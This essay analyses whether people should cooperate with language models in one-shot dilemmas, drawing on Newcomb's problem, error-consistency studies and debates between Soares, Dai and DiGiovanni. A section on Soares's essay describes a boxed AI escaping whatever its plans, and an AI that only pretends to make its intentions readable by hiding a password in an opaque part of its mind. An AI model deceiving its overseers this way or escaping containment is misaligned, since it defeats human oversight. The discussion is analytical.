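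Prisoner's dilemmas show similar gaps. Qwen, for example, cooperated in every round, while people usually defected. Most game studies let the players meet repeatedly, as in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023). Binz and colleagues used economic games from that study as one of their tests of generalisation, and Centaur predicted people's responses in them better than Llama did. However, players in a repeated game can reward and punish each other, so a model could match people throughout the game without sharing any of the reasons that guide their choices in a one-off game.

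Researchers can also ask models which theory of choice they prefer, which is closer to asking for their reasons. The answers can change after training unrelated to philosophy, as Kimi K2.6's did. A stated preference could come from the books and forum posts in the training text and play no part in the model's decisions.

Newcomb's problem can help test whether models and people choose for the same reasons. If the closed box holds either *B* dollars or nothing, and the visible box holds $1,000, an evidential reasoner takes only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5 + 500/*B*. This threshold is 50.05% for a prize of $1 million, 55% for $10,000 and 75% for $2,000. A causal reasoner always takes both boxes. By varying the prize and the accuracy, an experimenter could see whether a model that calls itself an evidential reasoner changes its answer at these thresholds, or just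 takes one box whenever a text looks like Newcomb's problem. Giving people the same variations would show whether they and the model change their answers in the same places. This would be a much stricter test of generalisation than counting how often each takes one box.

### Why shared mistakes say more than shared successes

Two pupils who both answer 35 to 52 − 17 may have used any correct method, or a calculator. If both answer 45, they probably took the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever was on top. If so, we would expect both to answer 35 to 71 − 46, where the right answer is 25. Agreeing on a wrong answer is much less likely to be an accident, because there are many wrong answers and only one right one.

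To use this idea on people and models, researchers have to allow for how often each is right. The correction is the one described earlier for the woman and the model, error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) proposed for comparing people with networks that classify images. Suppose a woman and a model each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their mistakes fell independently, they would both be right on 64 questions and both wrong on 4, so the expected agreement is 68%. The score then depends on how many of their mistakes fall on the same questions:

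| Questions both get wrong | Questions both get right | Agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 64 | 68% | 0 |
| 12 | 72 | 84% | 0.50 |
| 20 | 80 | 100% | 1 |

Error consistency has two weaknesses that the table doesn't show. It counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they differ, so it would treat a pupil who says 45 and one who says 36 as alike. The score also still depends on accuracy, even though it corrects for accuracy. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's error consistency with people has to approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. If the model in the example got 99 questions right, and its only mistake was on a question that the woman also got wrong, the score would be only 0.08. On easy questions, the best current models may look unlike people only because they rarely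 make mistakes. Using questions that are hard for both people and models avoids this problem.

Most comparisons of this kind between people and networks use images. *LAION-C* (2025) reported values between 0.15 and 0.45 for a range of vision models on a set of deliberately distorted pictures, and interpreted them as a sign of large differences. On the black silhouettes used by Athreya and Malladi, the strongest recent models scored 0.54 to 0.59 with people, higher than the 0.489 that people scored with one another.

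That does not make those models more humanlike than people. Each person makes some mistakes that nobody else makes, which lowers the agreement score between any two people. A model that fails on exactly the pictures most people find hard, and makes no other mistakes, will agree with each person better than people agree with each other. All these figures pool results over many pictures.

Language models share many more mistakes with each other than chance allows. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of different wrong answers by counting how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used two large sets of multiple-choice results:

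| Set of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, expected by chance | Same wrong answer, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |

If we apply the same correction to these figures, the excess over chance is 0.34 on the first set and 0.40 on the second. Models agreed more when they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more, even when different companies had built them to different designs. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

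Some of this agreement may come from the questions. The chance figures are calculated as if every wrong option were equally likely to be chosen, but test writers usually include one that looks right to a careless reader, and two otherwise unrelated systems could both choose it. The easy and hard dilemmas raised the same problem. The questions cannot explain why models from the same company agree more than models from different companies, since all the models answered the same ones.

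Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and calculated the differences between each model's ratings and a human's. For a typical pair of models from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation comes from subtracting the same human rating from both models' ratings, not from the models differing from people in a shared direction. Even if the two models and the human gave unrelated ratings with the same spread, the differences would have a correlation of 0.5.

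Kim and colleagues describe a better comparison from Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that language models' responses on creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. Many of the same causes shape different models' responses, including similar designs and overlapping training text, and copies of one model share all of these causes. A model's link to another model may therefore be much stronger than its link to the woman, although correlated errors are measured across many choices and don't show what happens in any one of them.

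Mistakes are harder to study in dilemmas, because people do not agree that either choice is a mistake. The closest substitute is an influence that nobody would defend as a reason for choosing. Suppose people cooperate 10 percentage points more often when an experimenter lists cooperation first, and a model does the same. If writers never discuss the order of options, the model is unlikely to have learned the effect as a fact about people, and a shared weakness in how people and the model weigh choices becomes a more plausible explanation. But a model trained on millions of recorded choices, as Centaur was, could have learned the effect directly from those records. So researchers would need a quirk that appears in people but not in the model's training data.

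## What follows for a one-off choice between a person and a model?

A woman who plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a language model has to choose before anyone knows what the model computes. She can still ask what she should do if it were a particular kind of model, and four hypothetical models are enough for this. The first replays a stored human answer, the second samples from the range of human answers, the third shares a piece of reasoning with her, and the fourth predicts her move and then acts to achieve its own goals. As before, *c* is the probability that the model cooperates if she does, and *d* is the probability that it cooperates if she defects.

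### A recording and a sampler

Suppose the model has stored the answer "cooperate", which somebody once gave to this dilemma, and returns it every time. Then *c* and *d* are both 1. With the million-dollar payoffs, the woman gets $1,000,000 by cooperating and $1,001,000 by defecting. With Hofstadter's, she gets $3 by cooperating and $5 by defecting. She should therefore defect, unless perhaps the person who gave the answer reached it by the same procedure the woman uses. In that case, a functional reasoner treats the recording as that procedure's output and cooperates.

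The sampler cooperates 60% of the time, like the writers of the 60/40 story, and its choice doesn't vary with the person's. So she expects $600,000 from cooperating and $601,000 from defecting, or $1.80 and $3.40 with Hofstadter's payoffs.

### A shared routine

Now suppose that the woman and the model have a routine in common, perhaps the step from "the other player may reason as I do" to a decision. With probability *s*, this routine settles both choices, and they match. Otherwise, the model cooperates with probability *r*, whatever she does. So:

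- *c* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*r*
- *d* = (1 − *s*)*r*

The conditional difference, *c* − *d*, is simply *s*, so the million-dollar payoffs require *s* to be above 0.001, whatever *r* is.

With Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating earns 3*c* and defecting earns 5*d* + (1 − *d*), or 1 + 4*d*. Cooperating is therefore better when

3*s* + 3(1 − *s*)*r* > 1 + 4(1 − *s*)*r*

Subtracting 3(1 − *s*)*r* from both sides gives 3*s* > 1 + (1 − *s*)*r*. Collecting the terms in *s* gives *s*(3 + *r*) > 1 + *r*, so *s* must exceed (1 + *r*)/(3 + *r*). If *r* is 0.6, the threshold is 1.6/3.6, or 4/9. It rises with *r*, from 1/3 for a model that otherwise always defects to 1/2 for one that otherwise always cooperates.

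With *r* at 0.6, the woman's expected winnings are:

| *s* | Cooperate (million-dollar) | Defect (million-dollar) | Cooperate (Hofstadter) | Defect (Hofstadter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $600,000 | $601,000 | $1.80 | $3.40 |
| 0.1 | $640,000 | $541,000 | $1.92 | $3.16 |
| 0.3 | $720,000 | $421,000 | $2.16 | $2.68 |
| 4/9 | $777,778 | $334,333 | $2.33 | $2.33 |
| 0.6 | $840,000 | $241,000 | $2.52 | $1.96 |

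Someone who thinks *s* is about 0.1 should therefore cooperate in one game and defect in the other. Much of the argument about whether people should cooperate with AIs leaves the payoffs vague, even though the answer depends on them at values of *s* like this one.

The routine counts towards *s* only if it determines the final choice. Suppose the woman reaches "cooperate" by the shared routine, infers that the model will cooperate too, and then switches to defecting for the extra $1,000. The routine hasn't determined her choice, and if the model has the same second thought, both defect. It also doesn't help if the model never considers that the other player might reason as it does, even if it is like her in every other way, including how it reasons about money and risk.

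As with the copies of Kimi, an evidential reasoner, unlike a functional one, also needs to be unsure what the routine will output.

### A forecaster with its own goals

The last model forecasts her move correctly with probability *a*. With probability *q*, it makes the move it forecast for her. Otherwise, it defects regardless of the forecast, which increases its own winnings. Then *c* is *aq*, *d* is (1 − *a*)*q*, and the conditional difference is (2*a* − 1)*q*. If *q* is zero, even a perfect forecaster always defects, so its move does not depend on hers.

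If the forecasts are right 90% of the time, the million-dollar payoffs require *q* to be above 0.00125. With Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating is better when 3*aq* > 1 + 4(1 − *a*)*q*, so *q* must exceed 1/(7*a* − 4), which is 0.43 at 90% accuracy. Below an accuracy of 5/7, or about 71%, cooperating is not better for any value of *q*.

If a model wants money for itself, there is no obvious reason for *q* to be above zero. Whatever it forecasts, it does better by defecting. It has a selfish reason to return cooperation only if the person's choice depends on whether it would, so she must be able to tell a model that returns cooperation from one that only looks as if it would.

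### The rock that always cooperates

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares (2022) argues against the common belief that agents who follow FDT are friendly to one another by nature. (Soares uses the name "logical decision theory" for whatever finished theory FDT turns out to be a draft of.) If a being puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another without predicting anything, an FDT agent offered both boxes takes both. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, the agent defects. It cooperates only with players whose choices are sensitive to its own, though the sensitivity can be slight.

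Soares allows one exception, a world in which 10% of the players are such rocks and the other 90% cooperate only with players who would cooperate both with them and with a rock. With the million-dollar payoffs, an agent that always cooperates gets $1,000,000 a game there, while an agent that always defects averages 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000, or $101,000. An FDT agent in that world would cooperate even with rocks, but Soares doubts that the real world is anything like it.

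The case so far has been a woman facing a recording. In most of his essay, Soares considers the reverse case, asking whether a superintelligent AI that wants only paperclips would leave anything for people. Here the person is the rock. She keeps the AI in a box and decides whether to let it out. She thinks there is a 50% chance that it will later hand over half of the universe, so she expects a quarter of the universe on average and opens the box. She would have opened it for a treacherous AI by the same reasoning. The AI therefore gets out whether or not it plans to share, and it makes twice as many paperclips if it keeps everything.

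An AI in this position has a reason to make its intentions readable, but a stronger reason to only pretend to. Soares imagines an AI that hides a password in a part of its mind that people can't understand. It cooperates with any alien clever enough to read the password and defects against everyone else.

People could well do better than chance at approving good AIs and rejecting bad ones over many designs. But he argues that a particular AI should care whether the person's decision about its own code depends on what that code will do. Suppose an inspector approves only well-documented systems, and trustworthy systems are documented more often. Her approvals would correlate with trustworthiness overall, but an untrustworthy system with good documentation would pass every time. Pooling easy and hard dilemmas is misleading in the same way.

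Soares adds that anyone who could read an AI's mind well enough to strike this bargain could probably build an AI that was good to people without one. That may be right about bargains over half the universe, but a commenter objects that AIs might still use a tiny share of their resources, between a millionth and a trillionth, to help people. The size of the favour matters here, as it does in the table, since a small favour needs only a weak reason. Soares replies that a superintelligence could become almost certain that the person wasn't looking in the right place. He estimates that refusing even a single star system would take about 75 bits of evidence, or odds of roughly one in 40 billion trillion that the person was looking in the right place.

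That estimate is about superintelligences. A present-day language model that knows little about a stranger couldn't rule out a link with her nearly as confidently, so although Soares's test still applies to the woman's case, his pessimism doesn't carry over unchanged.

### Could people ever have passed the test?

In a comment on Soares's essay, Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, suggested that Yudkowsky had helped to cause the belief that Soares was attacking. About fifteen years earlier, Dai and Yudkowsky had discussed a game in which clever players can work out which rounds nobody else will see. Yudkowsky had argued that clever players should cooperate even in those rounds, because less clever players would otherwise foresee their defection. Dai took this to imply that people could cooperate with an FDT agent in a single round. In the case of AI, people would "cooperate" by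 building a superintelligence that doesn't share their goals, and the superintelligence would "cooperate" by treating people well.

Yudkowsky answered that his less clever players were meant to be less limited than people. They couldn't compute the numbers that marked the private rounds, but they could otherwise simulate the other players faithfully. He apologised for not realising that the discussion was about humans. Dai replied with a later passage from the old thread in which Yudkowsky was plainly describing a game between Dai and a cleverer player.

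The passage gives some support to both. It puts a human in the game, but warns that he will suffer if the clever players calculate that he isn't correctly working out what they would do, because his act then doesn't depend on theirs. So the condition that Soares states in 2022 was already there. Yudkowsky seems to have changed his mind about how easily a person could meet it. Dai remembers him as too optimistic about that, and by the end called the whole matter a historical footnote.

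Another commenter thought that people don't meet the condition when they build AI, since they would build it whether or not it was going to be kind to them, which puts them in the position of the rock. Learning to predict an AI well enough to change this might be harder than giving it good goals directly. The commenter also said that people who can't predict the AI this well aren't in a true prisoner's dilemma. Dai objected, correctly, that the dilemma was designed so that neither prisoner could respond to the other's choice. Yudkowsky introduced the idea that players could do so anyway, by simulation or by logical inference.

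All of this concerns the forecaster case, in which each player has to work out what the other would do. The shared routine doesn't require that. The FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* notes that agents who trade by predicting each other usually want to verify that their partner is cooperating, while agents who rely on their similarity don't. The woman's choice could be linked to the model's even if she couldn't simulate the model.

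### Adding up weaker reasons

A more permissive approach treats the link between two players as one reason among several. Its example is a pair of civilisations that see each other through a wormhole and will never meet again. One person from each plays a single round. A player who cooperates takes a 1% chance of dying, and a player who defects gives the other a 2% chance of dying. Three quantities bear on the choice:

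- *K*, for kindness, is how much the player values the other's survival compared with her own.
- *C*, for correlation, is the conditional difference that comes from the two reasoning alike.
- *R*, for reciprocity, is the conditional difference that arises because the other player predicts her and responds to the prediction.

Cooperating exposes her to a 1% risk. It also brings an expected gain of 2% × (*R* + *C*) in her own safety, and the other's expected gain in safety is worth 2% × *K* to her. She should therefore cooperate if *R* + *C* + *K* exceeds one half.

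The sum slightly overstates the case for cooperating because it leaves out the risk that the other player takes by cooperating, which also matters to her if she is kind. If *K* is 0.25 and *R* + *C* is 0.25, the full calculation comes out just against cooperating. For small values, the difference is negligible.

In these terms, *R* and *C* are both zero for the recording and the sampler, *C* is *s* for the shared routine, and *R* is (2*a* − 1)*q* for the forecaster. Kindness can be a reason to cooperate with any of the four. With the million-dollar payoffs, the threshold for cooperating falls from 0.5 to 0.001, so a woman who thinks a dollar in the model's hands is worth more than a tenth of a cent to her should cooperate even with the recording. Seeing people cooperate with models at such stakes is therefore almost no evidence about whether they believe their choice is linked to the model's.

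This approach doesn't assume a strong link. *C* is probably above zero but may be extremely small for someone who has watched others play. *R* would require much better predictions than people can make of one another today. But reasons that are weak alone can support each other, especially for someone who cares about more than her own survival.

Suppose a model can't tell 1,000 people apart, accurately forecasts how often the group will cooperate, and cooperates with each person at that rate. A woman in the group thinks that if she cooperates, about another 5% of the group will too. If she is purely selfish, she should defect, because she would take a 1% risk to reduce her danger by 5% of 2%, or 0.1%. If she cares equally about everyone in the group, she should cooperate. Fifty more people would each take a 1% risk, causing half a death on average, but the model would cooperate 5 percentage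 points more often with all 1,000, saving one life on average.

The shakiest assumption is that the model's forecast for the group follows what the group does. A language model might well forecast people in general better than any one person, but if its forecasts come from old text, they won't respond to how people choose now. Most of the benefit then disappears, at least for an evidential reasoner who already knows what the text contains.

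### Do linked agents share values?

The calculation for the group also assumes that the people who lose and the people who benefit matter equally to the woman. DiGiovanni expects this kind of assumption to fail because he thinks linked agents will mostly share values, and he suspects that this limits advanced superintelligences as well as humans and early AIs. His view conflicts with *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), in which agents gain by cooperating with similar agents who have different values.

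With the wormhole payoffs, whether the woman should cooperate depends on which players she is linked to. Suppose there are a very large number of such games, 10% of the players share her values, and she is indifferent to the rest. Her cooperation is evidence that some other players cooperate too. If those players are a cross-section of everyone, she cares about 10% of the people who take the 1% risk and about 10% of the people spared a 2% risk, so the gain is twice the loss. If she is linked only to players who share her values, she cares about everyone who takes the risk but still only about 10% of those who benefit. For each linked player who cooperates, she counts a loss of 1% and a gain of 0.2%, so she should defect. The loss and gain would be equal if half of all players shared her values.

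The position could be worse when a person faces a model. If the woman's choice is linked mainly to other people's choices, and each of them also faces a model, her cooperation is evidence that people in general are giving money to models, which is bad news unless she values what the models do with it.

Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (ECL is evidential cooperation in large worlds), explains where the link between reasoning and values might come from. Buhler credits DiGiovanni with making the same case better, but sets out the conditions for a link in detail. Two agents must hold compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways, and have seen compatible evidence. Agents who meet all these conditions will usually have a common origin, which tends to give them common values. Buhler compares them to two animals that look and behave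 exactly alike, which are probably related, although unrelated species sometimes evolve the same features.

He also thinks the link is fragile. A woman may respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood or on who presents it, so she may not be linked even to herself on another day. If so, she should expect *s* to be small for a language model. But Buhler treats the link as either present or absent for simplicity. If fragility instead makes the link hold only sometimes, it lowers *s* without reducing it to zero. A link that held one time in 500 would be enough for the million-dollar payoffs but not for Hofstadter's.

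His main practical objection is that people can't work out what the agents linked to them value, so they don't know whom to help. This doesn't affect the woman much, because the dilemma states the payoffs. The claim about common origins is more relevant, and language models are an awkward case for it. They learn from human text, which may give them both human ways of arguing and human values. Post-training can change a model's goals after it has learned to reason. The result could be a rare agent that reasons somewhat like the woman but has different goals. Goals are an input to any decision procedure, though, so she and the model may act differently even if they share a procedure.

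Supporters of cooperation between distant agents reply that agents with very different values could all face the same abstract choice of whether to commit to helping everyone who makes the same commitment. They could be linked on that choice even if they wouldn't be linked on any concrete one. But when an agent later has to give something up to honour the commitment, she faces a concrete choice, and she may be linked only to others in much the same situation. In a single round against a model, the woman has no earlier stage at which to commit herself.

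### Where the positions still differ

Nobody in this debate thinks the link gives the woman a reason to cooperate with the recording or, if she knows its rate, with the sampler. Writers disagree about the other two models, partly because they have different ones in mind. Soares is thinking of a forecaster far more capable than people, to which a person looks like a rock. The additive approach starts from strangers with a weak shared routine and counts anything that might add to it. DiGiovanni also has a shared routine in mind, but among many distant agents, and he doubts that it often connects agents with different values.

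These views would all be true if *s* were small for most pairs of agents and close to zero between people and a superintelligence. The woman would then cooperate with a present-day model for a million dollars and defect for three.

A deeper dispute is about what *s* measures. For a functional reasoner, *s* is the chance that the model's choice depends on a procedure she is also running, which assumes she can regard herself as a procedure. In *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, DiGiovanni questions whether she should. He argues that the intuition in favor of cooperating with an exact copy doesn't show that she should, because an evidential reasoner who thinks of herself as a physical thing also cooperates with her copy. The evidential reasoner only has to ask what to expect if her brain goes through the process she calls deciding to cooperate, given everything else she knows, including her own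 reasoning so far.

One commenter defended the functional view because it could at least be made exact. An AI that knows its own source code can define the consequences of an act as whatever follows logically from the statement that this code outputs the act. No agent, however intelligent, could know itself as a physical system in as much detail. But the commenter did not know how to apply the theory to humans, who don't know their own source code, and was somewhat suspicious of the approach for that reason. So in a game between a person and a model, perhaps only the model can use the functional definition of *s*, if either can.
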